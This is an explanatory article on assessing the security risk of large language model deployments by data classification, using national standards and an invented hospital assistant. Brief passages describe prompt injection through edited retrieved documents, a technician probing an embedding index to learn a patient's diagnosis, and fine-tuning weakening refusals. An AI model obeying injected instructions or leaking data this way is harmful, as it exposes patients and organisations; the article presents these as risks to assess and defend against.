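# Security assessment of large AI models by data classification and risk analysis

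## What a security assessment of a large model is

A security assessment of a large model is a structured examination of the harm that could result when an organisation uses or releases the model, and of whether the organisation can accept that risk. A large model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many tasks. Usually it is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. In an assessment based on data classification, assessors first sort the data by type and by the harm that would result if they were disclosed, altered or lost. They then work out how that harm could happen, how likely it is and how severe it would be.

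### The system, the assessors and the decision

Assessors examine a working system, of which the model is only one part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, divide a deployment into six parts, written as S = (M, C, D, T, A, H). M is the model, and C is the software that assembles its input. D is the data sources the model can reach, and T is the outside programs, or tools, it can call, such as email or a database. A is the authority people have delegated to the model, and H is human oversight, including the response to incidents.

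A change in any of these can change the risk even if the model stays the same. Natanzi and Tang give medium priority to a public chatbot without tools and high priority to an assistant that searches a company's private documents. They also argue that tools and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size. Their ratings are judgements based on a literature survey, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a malicious instruction that does nothing in an isolated chatbot can do real damage if the model has permission to write to a database.

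Suppose a hospital plans to give its 2,000 staff an assistant built on a large language model. An outside vendor hosts the assistant, which answers questions using public leaflets, staff rotas and patient records. The hospital has to decide whether its staff may use it, and on what conditions.

In a case like this, no single party sees the whole system. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, according to a report on attacks against machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). The hospital knows its own records and staff but may know very little about what went into the model. Assessors can therefore come from several kinds of organisation. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) applies to the companies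 that provide such services, and government departments and third-party evaluators can use it as a reference. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written for information systems in general, is meant for a wider range of readers, from chief executives and procurement officers to auditors and penetration testers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

The most consequential decision an assessment can support is whether to authorise a system to operate. NIST's guide also lists decisions about which supplier to choose, whether to connect one system to another, and whether to restrict a service until a newly discovered weakness is fixed. A company that develops models faces a related decision about releasing them.

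### What security protects, and what risk means

Information security has three traditional aims, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes from US federal law. Confidentiality means that only authorised people obtain the information. A porter who gets the hospital's assistant to reveal a patient's diagnosis has breached it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the information, for example by changing a dose in a leaflet. Availability means that people can reach and use the information when they need it, which an outage during a night shift would prevent.

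The same data can need strong protection for its integrity and availability but none for its confidentiality. In one of NIST's examples, disclosing a power plant's sensor readings would do no harm, but altering or losing them could be disastrous. The hospital's leaflets, a milder case, are already public, but a wrong dose in one of them could injure somebody.

Each aim covers more when the system is a language model. According to Natanzi and Tang, confidentiality extends to the developer's hidden instructions and the training data, and integrity extends to documents placed in the model's input and any memory it keeps between sessions. Availability includes protection against users who run up the operator's bill with deliberately expensive requests. They also add five aims: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means that the model cannot go beyond what its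 user intended or its permissions allow. Privacy overlaps heavily with confidentiality. Agency control is harder to fit under the older aims, because a model can misuse a permission it legitimately holds.

NIST defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens someone or something, typically as a function of the adverse impact and the likelihood. Likelihood here is the probability of the harm in a stated period, and impact, or severity, is how bad the harm would be. An assessment needs both, because a leak of one ward's rota could be ten times as likely as a leak of the patient records and still be the smaller risk.

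Assessors estimate impact and likelihood by looking at threats and vulnerabilities. NIST names these four as the elements of a classic risk assessment. A threat is a possible harmful event, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it happen. NIST's 2012 guide lists human and machine errors, structural failures and environmental disruptions as threats, as well as attacks.

Data classification is only one part of a risk assessment. A sensitivity level, the rank that a scheme gives to data, indicates how bad a breach would be but not how probable it is. Patient records have the same level in a locked archive as in a chatbot's document store, even though the risks are very different. NIST therefore directs agencies to combine its security categories with information on threats and vulnerabilities.

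The results of an assessment are less precise than their format suggests. NIST's 2012 guide cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement", because they depend on the method, the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors. To partly address this, the guide recommends that assessors state their model of risk and give a reason for every value they assign, so that other experts can check whether they would reach the same result from the same evidence.

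### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

Data can enter a large model's work by several routes, and an assessor needs to know which one a given document took.

Training begins with a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and a language model tries to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad general knowledge. The model contains weights and doesn't store the text as files, but attackers can sometimes recover passages from it.

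Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. A developer might show the model ideal answers written by people, or train it on a large set of radiological images to improve it in that subject. In another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the kind they preferred. Organisations that did not build the original model can often fine-tune it too, which is one way private records can end up in the weights. Natanzi and Tang add that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of unsafe requests, because the new training rewards it for completing tasks.

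Retrieval gives a model documents to answer from without changing its weights. The system fetches the documents from a store and places them in the model's input. Typically, software has already split the documents into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the input with the question and the developer's instructions. In an example from NIST, a user asks a financial assistant about a company's cash flow, and the system adds the company's published results to the conversation before the model answers. The hospital assistant works the same way. Because instructions and documents both reach the model as text through the same channel, an attacker who can edit a document can attempt prompt injection, which is placing text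 in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions.

### The meanings of "classification"

The word has three uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse because all of them turn up in the same documents.

Data classification ranks data by sensitivity. For example, it would label patient records highly sensitive, but not leaflets.

Risk classification sorts risks by type but does not necessarily rank them. NIST groups attacks by the kind of AI system, the life-cycle stage when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The Standardization Administration of China lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content.

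In machine learning, classification means using a model to assign an input to one or more categories, as a spam filter does with email. The Chinese standard mentions classification models as one way to filter harmful material out of training data. Machine-learning classification can also be used for data classification, for example if a hospital trained a model to mark its documents as more or less sensitive.

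Chinese regulation separates classification (*fenlei*, 分类), which sorts data by type, from grading (*fenji*, 分级), which assigns a level. The two are usually not distinguished in English. Both terms come from Article 21 of China's Data Security Law, quoted in China Briefing's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*. Article 21 bases protection on the data's importance to economic and social development, and on the harm to national security, public interests, individuals or organisations if someone tampers with, destroys, leaks or misuses the data. Under the 2024 national standard, an organisation first identifies its data's economic sector, according to a legal commentary on LexBlog. A guide for agricultural and rural data, *农业农村数据分类分级指南*, also treats classification methods and grading rules separately. Two hospital datasets could therefore both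 be classified as "staff data" but have different grades.

Another Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), causes more trouble in translation because it means both "safety" and "security". The 2025 standard on generative AI uses "security" in its own English title. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. A Chinese *anquan* assessment may therefore be largely a test of what a model writes, and a good result is weak evidence that patient records are safe from theft.

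### Where the method came from

Long before documents were stored on computers, governments ranked them by how much damage their disclosure would do. The United States was using the marking "Confidential" by 1936, and its present levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, represent increasing damage to national security. Civilian data classification adopted the idea of levels but left government secrets under the older system. NIST's 2004 standards exclude formally secret information, and the Chinese agricultural guide excludes state secrets and military data. NIST also extended the ranking to cover integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

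The analysis of likelihood and harm developed alongside this in information security. NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002) was the US government's reference until the 2012 guide replaced it.

Security assessment has only recently been applied to AI, and the work is unfinished. NIST has published a preliminary draft of a profile that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. At a workshop on the draft in January 2026, NIST also reported on its work to tailor its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and participants asked how long such a profile could stay stable.

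### The steps of an assessment

The sequence below combines the order that Chinese rules prescribe for data with the cycle in NIST's 2012 guide, in which an organisation frames risk, assesses it, responds to it and monitors it. No single standard contains the whole sequence. Framing comes first and includes deciding how much risk the organisation will tolerate. NIST does not recommend a tolerance for AI systems because the right one depends so much on the use. The organisation has to set its own, preferably before seeing any results it might be tempted to excuse.

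1. Inventory. Assessors list the data that the system can reach, along with its models, tools, users and permissions. Draft Chinese rules for financial information services put this first too: firms would have to create a data inventory and then classify what is in it, according to Linklaters' *New guidance on classifying data and identifying important data* (2026).
2. Labels. They give each kind of data a sensitivity level and attach a sensitivity label, a mark stating that level, to the documents and records.
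3. Scenarios. They describe how harm could happen. An attack scenario is a path from an attacker or a fault, through a weakness, to a harm. Natanzi and Tang would have them ask here what untrusted content can enter the model's input, which an inventory of the organisation's own data may not reveal.
4. Tests. They try the scenarios on the system and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim.
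5. Scores. They combine likelihood and severity into a rating for each scenario, so that the organisation can compare scenarios and deal with the worst ones first.
6. Protective measures. The organisation limits permissions, removes data, adds filters or requires human approval. Assessors then repeat the relevant tests and estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with the measures in place.
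7. Decision. A named official compares the residual risk with the tolerance set at the start and approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Natanzi and Tang's questions for this stage include whether the organisation could reconstruct an incident afterwards, down to the model version and the documents retrieved, and whether it has a plan for undoing the damage.
8. Reassessment. Threats, users and data all change, and in NIST's words the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time". A new version of the model, a new document store or a new tool sends the assessors back to the inventory.

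## How data are sorted and labelled by sensitivity

Once assessors have listed the data a system can access, they assign each kind a sensitivity level. Under both the American and the Chinese national standards, the level depends on how much harm a breach would cause. The American standard mainly covers harm to the organisation and the individuals it deals with, while the Chinese standard reserves its upper levels for data whose loss could harm the economy, public order or the state.

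### FIPS 199 and its three ratings

NIST set out its security categories in Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, published in 2004. US federal agencies must use the standard, and state governments and private operators of critical infrastructure may adopt it.

Assessors first divide the information into types, such as medical, financial or investigative. For each type, they separately rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A low rating means a "limited" effect, where the organisation can still do its main work but noticeably less well, or someone suffers minor harm. A moderate rating means a "serious" effect, which can include significant harm to people but not death or life-threatening injury. A high rating means a "severe or catastrophic" effect, where the organisation can no longer perform one or more of its main functions,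 or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

The same scale rates financial losses as minor, significant or major, but NIST attaches no amounts to these words and expects each organisation to apply them in its own context. This is reasonable, since a loss that a ministry would hardly notice could close a small clinic, but it also means that two organisations can correctly give identical data different ratings.

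NIST writes the result, the security category or SC, like this:

SC information type = {(confidentiality, *impact*), (integrity, *impact*), (availability, *impact*)}

In one of its examples, a law-enforcement agency holds extremely sensitive investigative information:

SC investigative information = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}

Confidentiality can also take the value NOT APPLICABLE, for information that is already public. The other two aims cannot.

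A system usually holds several types of information, each rated for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each of the three, the system takes the highest rating of any information it holds, a rule NIST calls the "high water mark". In NIST's example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system is therefore rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability.

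No system can be rated NOT APPLICABLE, even if everything in it is public. It still has password files, network tables and encryption keys, and somebody who obtained those could do damage. The lowest possible rating on each aim is therefore LOW.

Managers can also set a higher rating than the rule produces. In NIST's power-plant example, the rule produces a low confidentiality rating because the sensor readings are not confidential and the administrative information is only slightly so. The managers raise it to moderate because disclosing how the control system itself works would do more harm than its data ratings indicate.

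### The hospital's three collections

Under FIPS 199, the hospital might rate the data behind its assistant as follows.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaflets | NOT APPLICABLE | MODERATE | LOW |
| Staff rotas | LOW | MODERATE | LOW |
| Patient records | HIGH | HIGH | MODERATE |
| **The whole assistant** | **HIGH** | **HIGH** | **MODERATE** |

Most of these ratings are debatable. The leaflets get a moderate integrity rating because a wrong dose could injure a patient. If a leaflet covers a drug that could kill at the wrong dose, its rating should be high. Rotas also get a moderate rating, because a false entry could leave a ward short of nurses for a night.

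Patient records are the hardest to rate. Their confidentiality is high under NIST's definition because some patients are hiding from violent former partners, and a leaked address could get one of them killed. A hospital that considered only embarrassment and fines might rate it moderate. Integrity is high because a doctor could act on an altered allergy record. Availability is moderate, assuming the assistant works from a copy and staff can still open the originals elsewhere.

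Every rating of the whole assistant comes from the patient records. Even when a receptionist asks it about visiting hours, the hospital and its vendor have to protect it as a system with high confidentiality and integrity requirements. The leaflets remain public, because the rule raises only the level of the system that holds them.

The hospital could avoid some of this expense by running two assistants. One would hold only leaflets and rotas and be rated low, moderate and low. The other would hold the patient records and have fewer users. But neither could answer a question that needs both sets of data, such as which nurses on duty tonight have treated a particular patient before.

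### China's core, important and general data

China sets out its levels in *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (State Administration for Market Regulation [SAMR], 2024), a national standard that has applied since October 2024 and has the number GB/T 43697-2024. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, as the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC (2024) explains in its partial translation.

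Assessors grade data by who would suffer from a breach and how badly. The table below combines CISTEC's translation of the standard's main grading table with the four levels of general data that KPMG (2024) takes from the same standard.

| Who or what suffers | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Particularly serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Important | Core | Core |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | General, level 4 | Important | Core |
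| Individuals or organisations | General, level 2 | General, level 3 | General, level 4 |

General data that would harm nobody are level 1. When data could harm several parties, the standard's "strict principle of higher priority" bases the grade on the worst case.

The bottom row is likely to surprise a reader used to FIPS 199, because data whose leak would harm only one person are classed as general, however severe the harm. A patient could lose his job and his marriage if his HIV diagnosis leaked, yet the diagnosis would still be general data, probably at level 3 or 4. The general category covers all data that are neither core nor important, including most of what a hospital would want to protect.

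Alibaba Cloud's *Mapping between data classification and categorization templates and new national standards*, a help page for the company's labelling product, gives examples of the four levels. It places cities and product names at level 1, names and addresses at level 2, identity documents and account passwords at level 3, and genes, fingerprints and irises at level 4. These placements are the vendor's interpretation of an annex on general data that is informative, meaning it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

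Data can also be classed as important outside the grid, either because they are unusually precise or extensive or because an industry regulator has designated them as such. The standard's annex on identifying important data, which is normative (part of the rules themselves), lists 18 considerations. Most relate to matters such as military capability, energy reserves and infrastructure, but one covers data about the health of a national or regional population or the spread of disease. One hospital's patient records would therefore usually be general data, while a database covering every hospital in a province might well be important.

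The words "serious" and "particularly serious" still need interpreting, and other documents supply some numbers. *数据分类分级实践指南 2.0* (艾, 卜 and colleagues, 2024), an industry guide from the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch, uses a slightly different scale with an additional "slight" level. Its examples of slight harm include a leak of sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 customers and an outage of over two hours. A leak affecting more than a million customers or an outage of over 24 hours is particularly serious. Numbers like these help assessors reach the same answer, but they can also produce absurd results, such as rating a leak of 9,000 patients' HIV results "slight" by headcount. However, the guide also gives injury to people as an example of serious harm, and it says elsewhere that there is no scientific formula for grading data by content.

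A Chinese draft guide for financial information services, released for comment in January 2026, has four tiers and bases severity largely on geography and scale. Particularly serious harm to the economy includes widespread stoppages across one or more provinces. Serious harm affects one or more cities, or many companies in an industry. Ordinary harm affects few users in a small area for a short time. Harm has to meet only one of the conditions listed for a severity, so this guide also uses a highest-level rule.

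The British government has three levels for its information: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Nearly all everyday public business is Official, and the part that needs more care carries the additional mark Official-Sensitive, which is not a separate level. A memo about hospital parking and a patient's file could both be Official. A scheme with so few levels is easy to apply, but most of the protection for ordinary personal data has to come from other rules.

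The same level number can mean different things in different schemes, even within China. In the 2024 standard, level 4 is the top level of general data. The five-level version that 艾 and colleagues propose has at most three levels of general data, so level 4 is important data and level 5 is core data. A 2020 health standard, GB/T 39725-2020, also has five levels, but its level 4 is data that directly identify a person and its level 5 is data on particular diseases such as HIV. Alibaba Cloud describes its highest level as "core confidential data", but maps it to level 4 of general data in the 2024 standard, not to core data. A hospital that buys labelling software should ask which scheme its level numbers follow. It should also keep these levels separate from an application grade, which describes the risk of a whole AI application.

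### Combined and derived data

If two sets of data have levels L(a) and L(b), the highest-level rule gives their combination the level max(L(a), L(b)). This assumes that a collection is no more sensitive than its most sensitive item, which is often false. Two harmless items can be harmful together, an effect known as aggregation. The rule therefore gives a minimum level, and the correct level may be higher.

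Facts that don't identify somebody separately can do so when combined. Suppose a hospital admits 40,000 patients a year, or about 110 a day. An admission date alone fits about 110 people, and an age alone fits several hundred. But if the ages are spread evenly over 80 years, only one or two of the people admitted on a given day will be 47. Anybody who knows that a 47-year-old colleague went into hospital on 3 March can probably find her in a table without names. The health standard takes some account of this. According to Yan and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, it places ages and admission dates at level 3, for partly anonymised data that may still identify a person, and names at level 4.

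Combining sources can also reveal something that neither contains alone. One of the hospital's public leaflets might give the location of the night pharmacy, and the rotas, which have a low confidentiality rating, might show that only one pharmacist works there on Sundays. A thief with both would know where to find controlled drugs and when only one person is guarding them, so a moderate rating for the combined information would be easy to justify.

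The sensitivity of data also depends on their quantity. A leak of one patient's record harms that patient, but a leak of a million records could damage public trust in medicine or help a foreign intelligence service. According to a note to the Chinese grading table, in CISTEC's translation, data affecting individuals on a large scale may also affect national security or the public interest, in which case they would no longer belong in the bottom row. 艾 and colleagues suggest reconsidering the level whenever the volume of data changes markedly, for example by more than 20 per cent. They also say that data merged from different systems should never have a lower level than the original data.

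An AI assistant makes the old problem of aggregation easier to exploit. Finding the lone pharmacist used to require reading through leaflets and rotas, but a retrieval system can fetch both in answer to one question. Assessors therefore have to consider what users could learn from the documents together, and there are far too many combinations to check them all. A practical compromise is to look first at combinations that identify individuals, reveal security arrangements or cover a large share of the population.

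Processing data can raise or lower their sensitivity level. Derived data are produced from other data by summarising, combining, anonymising or training, and the 2024 standard has an informative annex on how to grade them. In the guide by 艾 and colleagues, the level can be lowered when identifying details are removed or the data's useful period has ended, and raised when a security incident exposes or damages the data. In the middle levels of the health standard, for example, a patient record is at level 4 while it identifies the patient directly, level 3 when partly anonymised, and level 2 when it no longer identifies anyone.

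The label on derived data should depend on what the data still reveal, because the name of the process that produced them is a poor guide to their sensitivity. Aggregation can produce the average age of a ward's patients, which reveals almost nothing to an outsider about any of them, or a table of HIV cases by village, which may identify the only patient in a small village. A discharge summary is much shorter than the full record but may contain its most sensitive line. Choosing a label for a model trained on patient records is a harder case of the same problem.

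### What wrong labels cost

Under-labelling gives data less protection than they need, and it is hard to notice because a sensitive file with a low label looks like a file that deserves one. 艾 and colleagues mention differences in experience and in understanding of the business as causes, and add that some employees deliberately mark sensitive data as harmless. These employees may only want to avoid the paperwork.

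An organisation that grades data too high spends money on stricter protective measures and loses time working around them every day. In the guide's example, general data need regular backups, and encryption only where circumstances call for it. Important data need encrypted storage, a backup at another site, two-factor login and real-time monitoring. Core data need real-time backups and limits on how often people can access the data.

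Over-labelling can also injure people in a hospital. If an allergy note is labelled too high and software hides it from a nurse, the patient may get the wrong drug. And if nearly every document carries the top label, staff have little reason to take it seriously, which can eventually weaken protection for the data that need it. 艾 and colleagues therefore advise organisations not to give all their data the same level.

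How finely an organisation labels its data also affects the errors. A label can apply to a whole database, a table or a single field. 艾 and colleagues allow an organisation with a lot of data to label tables first and fields later. This saves effort, but combined with the highest-level rule it causes over-labelling, since one column of diagnoses makes the whole table sensitive, including the columns of ward names and bed numbers.

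### Labelling by rules, classifiers and language models

A large organisation has too many documents for people to label them all, and it produces more every day. 艾 and colleagues describe three methods of labelling. People can label everything by hand in something like a spreadsheet, which suits small amounts of very sensitive data. Software can label everything, which is fast and finds data the organisation had forgotten about. This is now the mainstream method in China. Software can also propose labels for people to check. 艾 and colleagues rank this last method as the most accurate, though it is slower and more expensive, but they give no error rates to support the ranking.

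The simplest software uses rules. It looks for keywords such as "diagnosis" or patterns such as the 18 characters of a Chinese identity number. It may also compare a file with stored fingerprints of documents known to be sensitive, or read the names of database columns. Rules are cheap to run, and an auditor can see exactly why a document received its label. They work well when sensitive data have a fixed form but badly with ordinary language, because people can express the same fact in many ways. For example, a ward manager might write in the hospital's rota that "Anna is off until her chemo finishes". The file would then contain medical information about an employee, but no identity number and quite possibly no word on the keyword list.

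A trained classifier learns from several thousand documents that people have labelled, and it can recognise wording that no rule covers. However, it also learns the labellers' mistakes, and the training documents may include very few examples of the rarest and most sensitive kinds. If the hospital moves from typed letters to chat messages, a classifier trained on the letters may become less accurate without any obvious sign.

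A large language model can label a document when the hospital gives it the text and written definitions of the levels, and it can give a reason if asked. It needs few or no labelled examples and can use context, such as whether a sentence about cancer concerns Anna or a fundraising event. But it costs more to run than a keyword search, and the reason it gives may not be how it reached the label. It also has to read a document to label it, so an organisation that sends unlabelled documents to an outside model may disclose sensitive data before knowing that the data is sensitive.

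Software has to extract the text from files such as scanned letters and recordings before it can label them, and any errors in this step carry over into the label. It can then store the label in a separate list or write it into the data, for example as an additional field or a hidden watermark. 艾 and colleagues recommend an assessment before labels are written into the data, because this alters the data. With either method, software that acts on the labels depends on them being correct.

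The highest-level rule magnifies some labelling errors, because one item wrongly given the top level raises the whole file. Suppose that a program labels each item in a patient's file separately and wrongly gives the top level to 1 per cent of harmless items. If the errors are independent, the program will over-label about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) of files made up of 20 harmless items.

### Grading sensitive information in medical conversations

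Yan and Liu designed a test of whether language models can use context to label health data. It uses the 69,550 cases from 2020, with patients' names already removed, in MedDialog-CN, a collection of Chinese online consultations between patients and doctors. The levels are based on the five in the 2020 health standard, which puts information about diseases such as HIV at level 5 but has no rule for a patient who only asks about HIV, or whose doctor has just ruled it out.

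Yan and Liu provide their own rules. A confirmed diagnosis of one of five listed diseases, including HIV and syphilis, is level 5. A case that is suspected, ruled out by a doctor, or only mentioned as a possibility is level 2. A question about the disease that doesn't concern a particular person gets no level. A full name is level 4, a surname or exact date is level 3, and a month or year is level 2.

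Some of these rules are debatable. If a leaked message shows that a doctor suspects a named patient of having HIV, the patient could suffer much the same harm as from a confirmed diagnosis. Aggregation is again the problem, because the disease mention would be level 2 and the name level 4, so even the highest-level rule would not bring the message to level 5. Wording also affects the level: a disease that a doctor has ruled out is level 2, but a negative test result is level 3. Yan and Liu say their labels follow a stated protocol and do not claim that they are universally correct. A high score in their test would show that a model follows this protocol.

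The main test is designed to use about 500 mentions of sensitive information from at least 350 consultations. Each model labels each mention twice, once alone and once with the surrounding conversation. The difference between its two scores shows how much the context helped. A second test uses 300 pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "diagnosed with syphilis" and "syphilis has been ruled out". A model that reacts only to the word "syphilis" will give both texts the same sensitivity level. The difference is negation in 100 pairs, uncertainty in 100, whose illness it is in 50, and how specific the information is in 50.

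The evaluation also compares the models with three simple baselines. The first always gives the most common level. The second looks up the level for each type of information and ignores the context. The third adds hand-written rules for obvious cues, such as "not" or "suspected". This third baseline is valuable because if a few dozen rules do as well as a language model, the hospital has no reason to pay for the model or give it the data.

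Yan and Liu leave the comparison of models to future work, so their paper contains no accuracy figures for it. Its evidence comes from their earlier experiments, in which models had to both find and grade the sensitive items. The models performed relatively well overall but made recurring errors. They sometimes gave level 5 to diseases that a doctor only suspected or had ruled out. They also missed sensitive positive test results and treated exact and approximate dates inconsistently.

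For the new test, Yan and Liu define two measures of serious errors. Critical under-grading is the share of true level 5 items that a model places at levels 1 to 3. The false level 5 rate is the share of suspected, ruled-out, hypothetical or planned cases of the listed diseases that the model places at level 5. Neither measure has a published value yet.

The first values, when they appear, will be uncertain because confirmed sensitive items are rare in ordinary conversations. The plan allows for a larger sample if the first one contains fewer than 25 confirmed items at levels 4 and 5 combined. Even with 25 items at level 5 alone, a model that under-grades 11 per cent of such items would have about a one-in-twenty chance of under-grading none of them, since 0.89²⁵ is roughly 0.05. There may be fewer level 5 items than that, which would increase the uncertainty. The test also tells each model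 where the sensitive mention is, whereas software in a hospital would have to find it first and would miss some.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Every error has the same weight, although leaving a patient's diagnosis unprotected is usually much worse than restricting access to a public leaflet. Accuracy also depends mostly on how well the common kinds of document are labelled, and the most sensitive kinds are often rare.

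In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 documents, 100 of them sensitive. It estimates that over-labelling a document costs £2 in wasted staff time and that under-labelling one costs £1,000 on average, counting those that never leak. It then compares three programs.

| Program | Harmless documents labelled sensitive | Sensitive documents labelled harmless | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Cost of errors |
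|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 | 0 | 97.0% | 0.69 | £600 |
| Lax | 0 | 75 | 99.25% | 0.70 | £75,000 |
| Labels everything harmless | 0 | 100 | 99.0% | 0.50 | £100,000 |

The program that never finds a sensitive document is 99 per cent accurate. The cautious program is the least accurate of the three but by far the cheapest.

Macro-F1, one of the measures that Yan and Liu plan to report, is meant to help with rare levels. For each level, it combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of true cases the program finds. It then averages the results, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The program that labels everything harmless therefore scores badly. But the lax program still scores slightly higher than the cautious one, because macro-F1 penalises missed documents and false alarms in much the same way.

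Yan and Liu also plan to use quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger errors more heavily. On a five-level scale, the penalty for confusing levels *i* and *j* is (*i* − *j*)²/16. Mistaking level 5 for level 4 carries a penalty of 1/16, and mistaking it for level 2 carries a penalty of 9/16. This improves on plain accuracy, which treats all errors equally. But the formula is symmetrical, so labelling a level 2 item as level 5 also carries a penalty of 9/16, even though that error does not put highly sensitive data, such as a diagnosis, at risk.

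An organisation can instead count each type of error and multiply each count by the cost of that error. If n(i, j) is the number of documents of true level *i* that received level *j*, and c(i, j) is the cost of that mistake, the total cost is the sum of n(i, j) × c(i, j) over all pairs of levels. The organisation can also use these costs to decide how cautious its software should be. If a document has a probability *p* of being sensitive, labelling it harmless has an expected cost of £1,000 × *p*, and labelling it sensitive has an expected cost of £2 × (1 − *p*). The sensitive label is cheaper whenever *p* is above 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent.

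Such a low threshold would send many harmless documents to the top level, and the estimate of £2 would soon be wrong, especially if staff could not find what they needed to treat patients. The hospital might therefore have people check the doubtful cases. It also needs to check a random sample of the documents that the software labelled harmless, since these include the under-labelled files, which nobody would otherwise have a reason to open.

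## Where sensitive data end up in a large model

A sensitivity label protects only the copies of the data that carry it. For example, when a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant about a patient's allergies, software copies part of the patient's record into the prompt, the text the model receives. The model repeats some of it in the answer, and the vendor's servers may save both in a log. The hospital's data inventory has to include these copies as well as the original record. In *Research on the Standardization of Data Security Risk Assessment*, Yi and Yang (2026) count training data, prompts, outputs, operating logs and the intermediate products of training among the data to assess.

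### The places to list

The table shows who can usually access the data in each place and whether deletion works. Contracts and settings vary, so the hospital would have to check every row with its vendor.

| Where the data are | Who can usually reach them | Whether deletion works |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The developer's staff and contractors | Yes, if they find every copy and backup, but a model already trained on the data stays the same |
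| Fine-tuning set | The organisation adapting the model, and often its vendor | As for the training set |
| Document store | Administrators, and users through the assistant | Yes, including backups and temporary copies |
| Numerical index of the store | Administrators, and anyone who can search it directly | Yes, but often as a separate step |
| Prompts | The user, the operator and the company hosting the model | The model keeps nothing after answering, but logs may |
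| Conversation memory | The user, and other users if the software fails to separate them | Yes, if the operator can find everything stored, including summaries |
| Outputs | The user and anyone the user forwards them to | Only for copies the organisation controls |
| Logs | Operators, security staff and the vendor's support team | Usually after a fixed period |
| Weights | Anyone with the file, and users indirectly through the answers | Not reliably, unless the developer trains the model again without the data |

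Natanzi and Tang warn that the embeddings in the numerical index can leak information through their nearest neighbours, even though nobody can read a diagnosis directly from these lists of numbers. A technician with access to the index could enter "Anna Smith has HIV" and see whether the embedding of any stored passage was unusually close. This would still work if the hospital had deleted the document but not its index entry, so the index needs the same sensitivity level as the documents.

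Conversation memory often contains summaries of earlier sessions. These are derived data and can be hard to find. A search for a patient's number would miss a note such as "the user is worried about Anna's test result".

Data can also move from prompts, outputs or logs into a model's weights when a provider reuses them for training. Yi and Yang would require a new assessment whenever this happens, because the data then serve a new purpose. For example, a vendor that promised to delete its logs after 30 days could train a model on them after ten. Even if it deleted the logs on time, some of the patients' data might remain in the weights.

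Prompts sent to an outside vendor leave the hospital even when they are not reused. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* describes the usual protection as a contract requiring the removal of identifying details, although a rare combination of medicines may still identify someone. A more basic difficulty is that a nurse who asks about a patient's allergies has to indicate which patient she means.

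A Chinese draft standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), requires providers to classify and grade training data, control access to them and attach source information to each item. Source information makes it much easier to find and delete one person's data, but for data from users it includes the user's identity number, so it needs protection too. Sensitive personal information needs the person's separate consent or another legal basis. The agency's final version, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

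Protecting sensitive data in one place often does nothing to protect them in another. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation will not help if the document store lets users retrieve too much. Restricting the store will not protect a password that a developer has put in the model's hidden instructions.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model's weights are hard to grade for sensitivity because nobody can open the file and list the records in it, so researchers have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a training passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights contain information about it. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce a memorised passage.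 Some memorised passages can't be extracted by any known prompt.

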